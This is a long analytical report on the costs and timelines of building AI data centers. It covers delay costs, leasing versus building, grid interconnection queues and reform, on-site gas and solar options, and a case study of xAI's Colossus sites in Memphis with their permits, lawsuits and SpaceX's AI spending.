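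Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting. In the model, a late site still earns its revenue, but the revenue and most of the costs come later and are worth less today. At the model's interest rate of 6% after inflation, postponing $10 billion of value by a year loses 10 × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $0.57 billion, which is close to the $543 million in the table. Because the model discounts in whole years, its losses do not rise smoothly with time, and a delay that pushes the chip purchase into the next year looks cheaper than it should. The 6% rate suits a large technology company that pays from its own cash. A younger developer with a 10% cost of capital would lose about 9% of a site's value for each year of delay.

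Revenue is less certain. The model assumes an initial price of $10 per GPU-hour, although SpaceX's June price to Anthropic was only $5.27. It also assumes that chips are busy 70% of the time and are replaced every four years with chips that earn similar returns. A site of this size holds around 40,000 GPUs, so at full capacity it would earn 40,000 × 730 hours × 0.7 × $10 ≈ $204 million a month, close to the model's figure of nearly $200 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that 5% more revenue would add about 8.5% to the life-cycle value, while a year's delay removes about 5.5%, so a 5% error in the price forecast matters more than a year's delay. They present the results as tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure.

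The model probably understates what a delay costs a frontier developer, partly because it values compute at the rent the chips could earn. A developer that is short of compute may also lose customers and fall behind in research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss these losses, but a rental price doesn't capture them. If the developer instead leases 40,000 GPUs for the missing year at Anthropic's June price, it pays $2.87 more per GPU-hour than the owner's capital cost of $2.40. The difference is about $1 billion over the year, nearly twice the model's figure, though some of it pays for operation and electricity, which an owner would also have to cover.

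The cost of a delay also depends on whether the owner has already bought the chips. Based on the yearly capital costs calculated earlier at a 10% interest rate, the building and power equipment for a 100 MW site cost about $13 million a month, which rises to about $73 million once the chips are bought. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so most delays cost the owner closer to the lower figure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that this could change if developers sign long-term chip contracts with fixed delivery dates, because the chips might then sit in warehouses until the site has power.

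Most costs scale with capacity, so a year's delay to an entire 1 GW campus would cost around $5.4 billion on the same model. Such a campus rarely runs late all at once, because its buildings open one by one. This helps protect against delay, but it also causes confusion about what is running.

### Leasing existing capacity, leasing planned capacity, or building

Leasing machines that are already running is the fastest route, since the developer only has to set up and test its own systems, but such capacity is scarce and expensive. Anthropic took this route with SpaceX, in a deal that ITPro's *Reports* describes as covering up to 300 MW.

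A developer that leases unbuilt capacity has to wait for construction. In August 2026, Capelouto (2026) reported in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that Anthropic would pay $45 billion for 460 MW at Monarch, a campus that Nscale is planning in West Virginia. According to ITPro, Anthropic's access begins at the end of 2027, about 16 months after the news of the lease. That is less than the 24 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues would expect from approval. The date is still only planned, but it is plausible if Nscale had done much of the preparation before it found a tenant.

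A tenant depends on the same transformers and chillers as an owner but has less say over the schedule. Core Scientific, which supplies buildings to CoreWeave, had planned to deliver 250 MW to it by the end of 2025. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips delayed the work. In late October, Knuhtsen and colleagues could see that several buildings in Denton, Texas, had no chillers. An AI developer renting from CoreWeave would have been waiting for Core Scientific, with which it had no contract, to finish the buildings.

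OpenAI may have a longer wait for one of its campuses in New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing the site, Oracle will own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. Oracle said in June 2026 that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect the site to have power until 2029, because it needs a gas pipeline that regulators have not approved. OpenAI's compute could be two years late, even though OpenAI isn't managing the construction.

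Leasing planned capacity therefore saves time mainly when the landlord already has the power, equipment and crews that a new builder would have to find. The best operators have all three, keep land in reserve at several locations, order equipment early and have worked with local officials for years. A developer building its first data center has none of these advantages, and DataOne's experience in New Jersey suggests that a first-time developer's schedule will be too optimistic.

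But a developer can buy some of that head start and still own the site. Some firms now sell land with a grid connection in place or on the way, and experienced companies such as Crusoe build sites for others. If a developer buys a prepared site and hires a good builder, leasing saves only the time needed for work the landlord has already finished. A developer that wants ownership for security can also hire outsiders to build the site and then run it itself, though it would still have to supervise the builders.

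A developer that builds its own campus will still need to lease compute until the campus is ready. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that both companies, whose largest projects are mostly leased, were already looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW while gigawatt projects lagged. Matching one 1 GW campus would take 33 to 50 such sites, and each could have its own landlord and technicians to trust. A developer that builds for security reasons, so that it can rely on fewer outsiders, may therefore have to trust more of them for the two or three years before its campus is ready.

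## Getting electricity to the site

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026), a review of how AI data centers get and use power, reports that a data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, but the grid work needed to supply it can take five to ten years. A developer can therefore finish a building years before there is power to run the chips. Developers can wait for the grid, look for a site that already has a connection, or provide their own power plant. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute, so most developers care more about getting it quickly than about its price.

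### How a site gets connected

In most of the United States, a developer applies to the local electric utility. In many states a regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale market, also checks the plan. There are five steps:

1. Request. The developer tells the utility where the site will be, how much power it needs and when. Applying has cost little, so some developers file speculative applications in several places. To discourage this, operators are replacing first-come, first-served queues with ones that favor the projects most ready to build. Texas did so in 2026.
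2. Study. Engineers work out how much more power the lines and substations can carry without overheating, after subtracting what they have promised to others. They compare this with the site's maximum draw at the yearly peak in demand. The calculation generally ignores the site's ability to cut its use at that moment, so a utility may turn away a load that it could have served for all but a few hours a year.
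3. Upgrades. If the network is too weak, the utility plans new lines, substations or transformers and settles with the developer who will pay. New lines also need land and environmental studies.
4. Construction. Average waits for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.
5. Energization. The utility and the developer test the connection, and the site starts to draw power. Operators increasingly want proof that it will stay connected through a brief dip in voltage. In incidents in 2024 and 2025, more than a gigawatt of data center load dropped off the grid within seconds, according to Heidari (2026), in *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*.

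Utilities normally recover the cost of upgrades through electricity rates, so households can end up paying for equipment that serves a data center. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites a Virginia legislative report which found that data centers could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill. In *Covering electricity price increases*, Anthropic commits to paying higher monthly charges to cover all the grid upgrades its data centers need.

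The wait for a grid connection depends heavily on the region. Song and colleagues list seven years from planning to connection in Virginia, five in Atlanta and two and a half in Dallas. Virginia has 11.3 GW of data centers in operation and another 37.5 GW planned, so its queue is unlikely to clear soon.

New power plants, which data centers need for extra electricity, also have to wait in a queue to connect to the grid. Heidari reports that the median plant that opened in 2024 or 2025 had waited 5.2 years since requesting a connection, compared with less than two years for plants that opened between 2000 and 2007. Developers have withdrawn about three-quarters of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020. When one project withdraws, its share of the upgrade costs passes to other projects, and the grid operator has to study those projects again. Some of them then become too expensive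 and withdraw as well.

### New federal rules for large loads

The federal government regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, while states regulate sales to final customers, so a data center's connection falls partly under each. In October 2025, the US Energy Secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider rules for large loads. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to either defend their existing rules or propose better ones. One commissioner warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

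In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier plan by PJM, the grid operator for the District of Columbia and 13 states, including Virginia. PJM wanted to cut power to large loads that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. FERC said this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

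All six operators filed new proposals between November 13 and 19. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an article for investors, describes the main terms:

- PJM would study large loads and new power plants together in 12 months, about half the present time. Customers on its faster services would have to cut their demand within five minutes when told to. PJM would suspend a customer for 120 days after one failure and end the service after two.
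- MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, would charge a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and make customers pay for upgrades even if they never build.
- SPP, which covers the central plains, would spread no more than $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million of upgrade costs across the region, whichever is lower. A 1 GW campus would get no more help than a 50 MW one.
- SPP, MISO, New York and New England would automatically cut off large loads without firm service when the electricity price reached a set level, from $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP to $250 in New England.

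MISO's charges should drive out some speculative applications, which would help developers that intend to build. PJM's single one-year study, which Howland (2026) also describes in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, could help Virginia most. But faster studies would not shorten the wait for transformers. FERC still has to approve the proposals, and they would not apply to most of Texas or the Southeast, which lie outside these six markets. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) expect no significant improvement in connecting large loads for two to three years, because new reliability standards will take until at least late 2027 (*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*).

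### Ways around the queue

A developer that will not wait has five main options.

| Source of power | Lead time | Cost | Main permits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site with an existing connection | 18–36 months, to build the data center | A higher price for the site | Construction | The connection is too small for the next phase |
| On-site gas | 2 years with someone else's order, 4 or more with a new one | About $2 million per MW, plus fuel | Air pollution, pipeline | Turbines or pipeline arrive late |
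| Solar with batteries | 2 years | Roughly 20 to 60 cents per kWh | Land use, environmental review | A long cloudy spell, or too little land |
| Temporary plant, then the grid | 2 years for the plant, 4–5 for the grid | Both the plant and the connection | Air pollution, plus grid approval | The grid is late and the temporary plant stays |
| Flexible load | 1 year for PJM's proposed study, plus any construction | Lost computing, or backup power | Grid approval, plus air permits for any generators | The site misses an order to cut its use |

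Sites with spare capacity, such as old factories and land beside aging power plants, are the easiest to use, but they are limited in number. PJM's new proposal would also make it harder to build beside a power plant, because a data center could offset no more than 50 MW of its demand with a plant behind the same meter.

Gas is a popular way to power data centers, but generating equipment is scarce. The Better Data Center Project, which tracks the industry's power plants and their pollution, counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers in *How AI is powered* (2026). Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines, and Tom's Hardware gives a figure of six years in *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Anthropic avoided the wait by taking over orders that a supplier named OnePWR had placed with Caterpillar.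 It is paying $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of generators and should receive them within two years, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026).

The deal works out at $2 billion per gigawatt, including the means to install the machines. That is about 5% of the $41 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a whole campus, so a developer short of compute would probably accept a much higher price for early delivery. But only a few developers can buy someone else's place in line. Developers also need fuel, and Anthropic has warned investors that data centers will compete for the same gas supplies and pipelines. OpenAI's New Mexico campus already faces years of delay because it lacks a pipeline. Air permits can also be contentious, as they were for xAI's turbines in Memphis.

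Solar plants need no fuel or turbines, but they must store enough energy for the worst run of cloudy days. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about the same annual sunlight. Power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in Colorado and 61 cents in California, because the California site needs far more panels and batteries to get through its worst five days.

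Ghosh and colleagues propose starting with a temporary power plant and moving to the grid later. In their plan, gas generators and batteries start powering the first buildings after about 24 months. The developer installs and tests the main transformer and high-voltage breaker by month 36, before the utility is ready to connect the site. Grid power arrives between months 48 and 60, and the developer keeps a smaller set of generators for emergencies. The chips start running early and the site still gets cheap grid power, but the developer pays for two power supplies. If the utility is late, a plant meant for two years may run for five, under permits and fuel contracts written for a shorter period.

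Flexible load means promising to use less power when the grid is short. Song and colleagues cite an analysis finding that the US grid could take 76 GW of new load, a tenth of the country's present peak demand, if that load could be cut by 0.25%. Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, argues in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* that customers who are ready to reduce their use will get power faster. Ghosh and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a large cloud data center cut its power use by 25% for three hours and still met its service guarantees. Cutting power use to zero within minutes is harder, so many sites would need batteries or generators.

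### What idle chips add to the cost of power

Newkirk and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and in Berkeley, put a price on the wait. They compared four ways of powering 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs at 4,317 locations across the continental United States:

- solar panels and batteries, with alternating current (AC) distribution
- solar panels and batteries, with direct current (DC) distribution
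- a gas plant with diesel backup and no grid connection
- a grid connection

The site needs a peak supply of about 131 MW. For each location, the model calculates hourly demand based on the chips and the local weather, then finds the cheapest version of each off-grid design that can meet that demand at least 99% of the time. Under the grid option, the site buys electricity at the local industrial rate once the connection is ready.

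The usual way to compare power plants is to divide their lifetime cost by the electricity they deliver, with both discounted to the present. Newkirk and colleagues add the rental value of chips that sit idle while the developer waits for power:

idle-chip cost = number of GPUs × idle hours × rent per GPU-hour

At a market rent of $2.40 an hour, a year's delay costs 100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion. The full formula is:

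adjusted cost per kWh = Σ [(capital + running + idle-chip cost) / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] / Σ [energy / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

Here t is the year, Σ means the sum over all years, and r is the discount rate, which is 7% in the model. The extra half-year places each year's costs in the middle of the year.

In one of their examples, solar power in West Texas costs 33 cents per kWh with AC and 27 cents with DC. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so a DC site avoids the equipment and losses involved in converting power to AC. The saving is 6.2 cents per kWh before rounding and is worth $570 million at present value, which implies that the site uses about 9.2 billion kWh, discounted the same way ($570 million / $0.062). A third year without power costs $2.1 billion, or about $1.8 billion at present value. That adds at least 20 cents to each kWh ($1.8 billion / 9.2 billion), over three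 times the price of grid power in Georgia or East Texas.

The grid is generally the cheapest option until the cost of chips sitting idle while they wait for power is counted. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, solar takes two years to build and a grid connection takes between two and a half and five, depending on the region. Gas takes four years, because the turbines take 36 months to arrive and 30% of the 40-month construction job can't start without them (36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months). The researchers also tried a faster case in which gas takes three years.

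| Cheapest option after counting idle chips | Gas takes 4 years | Gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 84.9% of locations | 55.6% |
| Gas | almost none | 35.2% |
| Grid | about 15% | 9.2% |

The grid is the best option where the connection queue is short and either electricity is cheap, as in East Texas and Georgia, or sunlight is weak, as in Maine. With faster delivery, gas is the best option in much of the upper Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest.

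The model's weakest input is the wait for a grid connection. Newkirk and colleagues had no good data on how long large loads wait, so they used each region's median wait for new power plants, which can be very different. The model uses a three-year wait for Georgia, while Song and colleagues list five years for Atlanta, though they start counting at the planning stage. If large loads wait longer than power plants, the model underestimates the delay. PJM's one-year study would make it more likely to overestimate the delay.

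The model may also overestimate how long it takes to get gas power. Anthropic expects its generators within two years, the time the model allows for solar plants, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that projects with their own power plants opened a first phase in 13 months on average. Newkirk and colleagues also left out gas engines, which some data centers use instead of turbines. If more developers could get gas power in two years, it would be the better choice in many more places than the table suggests, especially at large sites, because big gas plants produce power much more cheaply than small ones.

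Solar has practical problems that the model leaves out. Some of the DC safety equipment is not yet on the market, and few electricians have worked on such systems. The model also assumes that developers can get land without delay. If panels produce a quarter of their rated power on average, a site that uses 1 GW around the clock needs at least 4 GW of panels. At the model's figure of 4.17 acres per megawatt, they would cover about 16,700 acres (26 square miles), before adding any panels for cloudy weeks. Few developers could assemble that much land in two years. But the model also leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, so the true cost of the grid option is higher.

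### Why the estimate is higher than Carnegie's

A year's delay costs about $1.6 billion per 100 MW of peak supply by Newkirk and colleagues' method, but $543 million in the Carnegie Endowment's model. Newkirk and colleagues count gross rent, treat a year of it as permanently lost, and subtract nothing for chips the developer has not yet bought. Carnegie's figure is net, because a delay in its model postpones revenue and most costs instead of erasing them. Carnegie also assumes a rent more than four times as high, so the gap would be even wider if both used the same rent.

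The gross figure suits a developer that has already bought its chips. Any other developer loses only the difference between what the chips would earn and what they would cost, which could change the choice of power supply. Newkirk and colleagues found that in half of all locations, the grid beats DC solar if a GPU-hour is worth less than $1.61. At a rent of $2.40, the net value falls below that once a chip costs more than 79 cents an hour to own and run. A developer that badly needs compute has more to lose. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June, a GPU-hour is worth $2.87 more than an owner's capital cost, so solar would still beat the grid in most places.

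By the same arithmetic, flexible load appears much cheaper than waiting. Shutting down all 100,000 GPUs for a quarter of one percent of a year, or about 22 hours, would cost some $5 million in rent, compared with $2.1 billion for a year in the queue. The penalties matter more than the interruptions, because a 120-day suspension by PJM would cost about $690 million if the site had no other power.

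Low price triggers are also a problem. A megawatt-hour runs about 760 of these GPUs for an hour, which is worth roughly $1,800 in rent, so a developer would pay far more than $250 to stay on. Wholesale prices often exceed SPP's proposed $25 trigger, so a data center on those terms would need its own plant for much of the year.

### What changes when a developer leases

A landlord may already have a grid connection or a place near the front of the queue for one. The Better Data Center Project estimates that about a quarter of the power for the sites Anthropic has contracted will come from on-site gas. The rest depends largely on grid connections that Anthropic's landlords and cloud suppliers have or expect to get.

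But the tenant can still end up paying for the power plant. Global Data Center Hub reports that payments under Anthropic's 20-year power and data center agreements rise annually, and that Anthropic bears uncapped fuel costs at some sites with gas plants. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one landlord's power purchases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) notes that the company also warned of pipeline risks.

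Leaving fuel costs uncapped in the contract is less risky than it sounds. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, a $1 rise in the price of gas per million British thermal units adds about 1.2 cents per kWh to the cost of electricity from a simple-cycle plant, which is less efficient because it does not reuse its exhaust heat. A site that used 1 GW all year would pay about $100 million more a year, just over 1% of the yearly capital cost of a campus that size. Being tied to one location for 20 years is a bigger commitment than taking on the fuel risk.

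Anthropic took on more of an owner's work when it bought 1.7 GW of generators, since it now has to find sites, fuel and permits for them. Owning the data center beside the plant is a smaller extra burden for a developer already doing that work.

### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, which would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

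Officials can also stop a project without a vote. A utility authority near Detroit suspended one data center's water supply for 12 months (Song et al.). In February 2026, New York senators introduced a bill to pause all new data center permits in the state (SiliconANGLE, 2026), while Democrats in Congress proposed making AI companies pay for any rise in electricity prices they cause.

The fastest ways to get power can provoke the most opposition. A grid connection raises fears about higher household bills, though Anthropic's promise to pay for grid upgrades may ease them. On-site gas avoids some of those fears but pollutes near people's homes. The Better Data Center Project estimates that 80% of Anthropic's on-site gas capacity will be simple-cycle turbines and engines, which emit more per unit of electricity than combined-cycle plants but are faster to build. Solar farms are cleaner but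 need far more land, so more landowners have to agree.

A tenant that meets opposition can sign its next lease in another county, unless it has already committed to the site for 20 years, while an owner cannot move its land, foundations or any power plant it has built. The owner can limit this risk by getting permits for the whole campus before building, but that delays the start of construction, when a developer short of compute is least willing to wait.

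## The Colossus data centers in Memphis

xAI owes its reputation for speed largely to one number. In September 2024 Musk announced that it had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100s online in Memphis in 122 days, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (2024). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and repeated the number when it prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets the 122 days beside an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. The two figures do not cover the same work. xAI started with a finished building, and it ran the chips on temporary power for months before the grid could supply them.

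### From an empty factory to 200,000 GPUs

xAI put its first site, now called Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux appliance factory that had stood empty since 2020. Two newsletters have pieced together the history from property records, permits and utility documents: Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* and Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything*. Two public bodies control the electricity there. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) serves customers in the city. It buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), whose board has to approve any new load above 100 MW.

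| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A holding company, Phoenix, buys the factory for $35 million | Infrastructure Research |
| March 22, 2024 | xAI's lease begins | Measured AI |
| June 5, 2024 | The public learns of the project | Infrastructure Research |
| July 9, 2024 | MLGW agrees to raise the site's 8 MW supply to 50 MW, and later to 150 MW | Infrastructure Research |
| September 2, 2024 | Musk announces that 100,000 GPUs are online | Hetzner |
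| November 7, 2024 | TVA's board approves 150 MW | Measured AI |
| May 1, 2025 | The 150 MW connection goes live | Measured AI |
| February 2026 | TVA's board approves another 150 MW | Measured AI |
| May 23, 2026 | xAI buys the building and its land for $185 million | Measured AI |

Musk gave no start date for the 122 days. Counting back from that weekend gives early May, about six weeks after the lease began. Counting forward from the lease gives July 22, which fits Measured AI's statement that the cluster came online in July. If the September date is right, xAI took a little over five months from the start of the lease. Hetzner wrote that xAI had chosen the site only in June, but the lease began before then.

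The 122 days do not include the site search, the lease negotiations, the original construction of the factory, or the grid connection. The first cluster needed about 130 MW, and Lockwood notes that in July 2024 the site had 8 MW. The existing substation could deliver no more than 50 MW, so gas turbines on trailers had to supply most of the rest.

The 150 MW connection went live 13 months after the lease began, so Colossus 1's time to power, which ends when the chips run on a reliable supply, was at least 13 months. Infrastructure Research reports that xAI finished the new substation in August 2024, but xAI could not have drawn 150 MW through it before the TVA board voted in November.

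The work inside the building was fast. Lockwood cites Nvidia as saying that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports xAI's claim that it then doubled the cluster to around 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more days. The site now has over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW of IT power.

### How xAI saved time

The factory came with strong floors, heavy electrical wiring and a water supply. xAI cooled the racks with liquid, which flows over the chips and through a radiator in each rack's rear door. This meant it didn't have to install the large air handlers of a conventional data center in the old building. It rented some of the chillers and split the order for racks about equally between Supermicro and Dell.

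The trailer turbines burned gas from a large main at the site. xAI had up to 18 of them in June and July 2024. By March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had counted about 35 in aerial photographs, with a total capacity of around 421 MW, enough to run the whole site without the grid.

To get grid power sooner, xAI built the new substation itself. Infrastructure Research says this took 97 days, compared with the 12 to 18 months MLGW usually needs. It puts the cost at $24 million, while Measured AI puts it at about $35 million. xAI recovers the money through rebates on its electricity bill, after which MLGW owns the substation. Even $35 million is small compared with the $300 million that 150 MW of gas generators would cost at the price Anthropic paid for its own.

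xAI also agreed to use less power when the grid is short. MLGW's chief executive refused to support the 150 MW connection otherwise. TVA can cut the site's demand by 50% to 80%, perhaps four or five times a year, for two to four hours at a time and with as little as five minutes' notice. Measured AI credits this agreement with getting xAI its 150 MW less than a year after it asked.

Tesla's Megapack batteries help Colossus 1 keep running during those cuts in grid power. The site has more than 240 Megapacks, each storing over 3.9 megawatt-hours, for a total of about 940 megawatt-hours. In principle, that could replace the 150 MW grid supply for six hours. xAI can also run its gas turbines during a cut, so the arrangement helps the grid but doesn't necessarily reduce local pollution.

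The batteries also smooth out swings in power demand, which matters most at a site with its own power plant. In training, all the GPUs start and stop calculating at nearly the same moment, and Musk has described swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Tesla's data show such swings disturbing the voltage frequency of generators and making the generators vibrate. The batteries discharge during the peaks and charge during the dips, which removes at least 70% of the variation.

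xAI also had chips when other developers were waiting for them, partly because it took some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, according to Hetzner. And it had money, having raised $6 billion from investors in May 2024. It was willing to commit before everything was in place. At its second site, xAI bought the building and lined up power before it had raised the money for the GPUs that Nvidia had set aside for it.

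### Colossus 2 and the power plant across the border

In February 2025, xAI paid $79.9 million for a Memphis warehouse of about a million square feet and two neighboring plots. The site became Colossus 2. Later that year, xAI bought another warehouse across the road, on the Mississippi side of the state line. Some sources call this second warehouse Colossus 3.

MLGW supplies the Colossus 2 site with only about 0.5 MW. The rest of its power comes from Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in July 2025. xAI rents turbines there through Stateline Power, a joint venture owned 50.1% by the turbine company Solaris and 49.9% by xAI. Colossus 1 used temporary turbines until it was connected to the grid, but xAI plans to replace the ones powering Colossus 2 with its own permanent gas plant.

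Again, the speed depends on who is counting:

- SpaceX says it brought the first cluster, of about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW, online in 91 days.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis counted six months from the purchase to the first 200 MW, compared with around 15 months at sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.
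- Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to February 28, 2025 and the first cluster to October 19, nearly eight months later.

Epoch AI's satellite images help explain the differences. In early September the site had enough chillers for 200 MW, but xAI had not finished connecting the turbines, so the six-month figure probably ends when the cooling was ready. Counting back 91 days from October 19 would give a start date in late July, five months after the purchase. Eight months is therefore the fairest figure to compare with other sites, and it is still about half the time SemiAnalysis found elsewhere.

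Growth beyond the first cluster was slower than observers expected. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis thought a gigawatt was possible within about three months. Epoch AI still estimated only 239 MW of IT power in January 2026, then 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. SpaceX says the second cluster took 64 days, but at least 86 days passed between the first cluster's start and the January image in which Epoch AI still counted only one cluster, so the 64 days must leave out some of the preparation. The site still passed 1 GW of facility power within 16 months of the purchase, which very few campuses of any kind have done.

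In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated the cost of those 946 MW at $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with $44 billion per gigawatt at a typical site. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the site's capacity to the 1,246 MW given earlier, and expects the site to reach 1,531 MW, at a total cost of $58 billion, in early 2027.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft gave a far lower figure for the first two clusters, $2.7 million per megawatt, or about a quarter of the industry benchmark. It suggests that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. The figure can only cover construction, because at that rate the two clusters' 430 MW would cost less than $1.2 billion, while Epoch AI's estimate with chips is $18.6 billion. It probably excludes much of the power plant as well, since xAI rents its turbines.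 The figure does suggest that reusing warehouses saves a lot of money on construction, but construction is the smaller part of the total cost.

### Permits, lawsuits and neighbors

The Southern Environmental Law Center said that most of the 35 turbines in Memphis lacked permits and made the site the city's largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. xAI began removing the temporary units around May 2025, as the grid connection and 15 permitted turbines with pollution controls replaced them. The permit limits those 15 to about 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

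xAI then installed a larger temporary fleet in Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no permits for turbines that stayed on trailers and left within 12 months, because they counted as mobile. The fleet grew from 18 to 59 by June 2026. In March 2026 the regulator issued a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines and about 1.2 GW, but none of the temporary machines is covered by it.

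The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. The suit alleges that they installed turbines without the required permits, and that the 27 then on site could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The plaintiffs' expert later estimated about 5,300 tons for a fleet of 57. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* also reports an alleged 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These are one side's estimates of what the turbines could emit, and no court has ruled on them. For comparison, xAI's own application for the permanent plant gives a maximum of 423 tons.

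xAI's defense is that it relied on the regulator. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has backed the company, calling the project the largest investment in the state's history. The federal government has gone further. In June it asked to join the case and dismiss it, as Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reported, arguing that the suit threatened national security because the military uses Grok, xAI's model.

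Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the suit but not end it on its own (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)). Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, welcomed the order and described such suits as a last resort for communities when regulators fail to act (Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026)). The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the case, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

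On October 30 Judge Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, and that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case.

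The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court treated each of the 27 turbines as one continuing violation, the maximum penalties for a full year would total about $1.2 billion. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX slightly more than that every month, so a fine alone would probably not make the turbines unprofitable for SpaceX. An order to shut them down would be much more serious, because neither Colossus 2 nor its neighbor across the state line has another source of power on that scale.

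Residents of Southaven have separately sued xAI and SpaceX over noise from the power plant, which they say has lowered the value of their homes (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). The companies want the court to dismiss several of the claims, calling the legal theories flawed (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

The sites' water use is also disputed, though it has drawn less attention. The advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer said in June 2026 that the Colossus sites were using more than 800,000 gallons a day from the source of the region's drinking water. xAI had begun building a plant to cool the sites with treated wastewater instead, but stopped work by April 2026. Musk said finishing Colossus 2 came first. The plant's expected cost has risen from $80 million to perhaps $200 million.

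Tennessee and Mississippi tax the project differently. xAI gets no property tax break in Tennessee, and Memphis has set aside a quarter of the tax on the company's AI property, up to $100 million, for neighborhoods within five miles. Mississippi exempts the company's computing equipment from sales tax and charges the power plant a third of the property tax it would normally owe.

### What SpaceX has spent

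SpaceX reports its AI business separately, but the figures also include the social network X and other products. The figures for 2025 and early 2026 come from its June filing, and later spending figures come from S&P Global (2026) and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| Period | AI revenue | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
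| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $2.6 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter | $7.6 billion | $16.4 billion |

SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The loss fell to $1.26 billion in the second quarter, when computing contracts brought in $1.6 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the third quarter, SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), but AI capital spending was still more than twice AI revenue.

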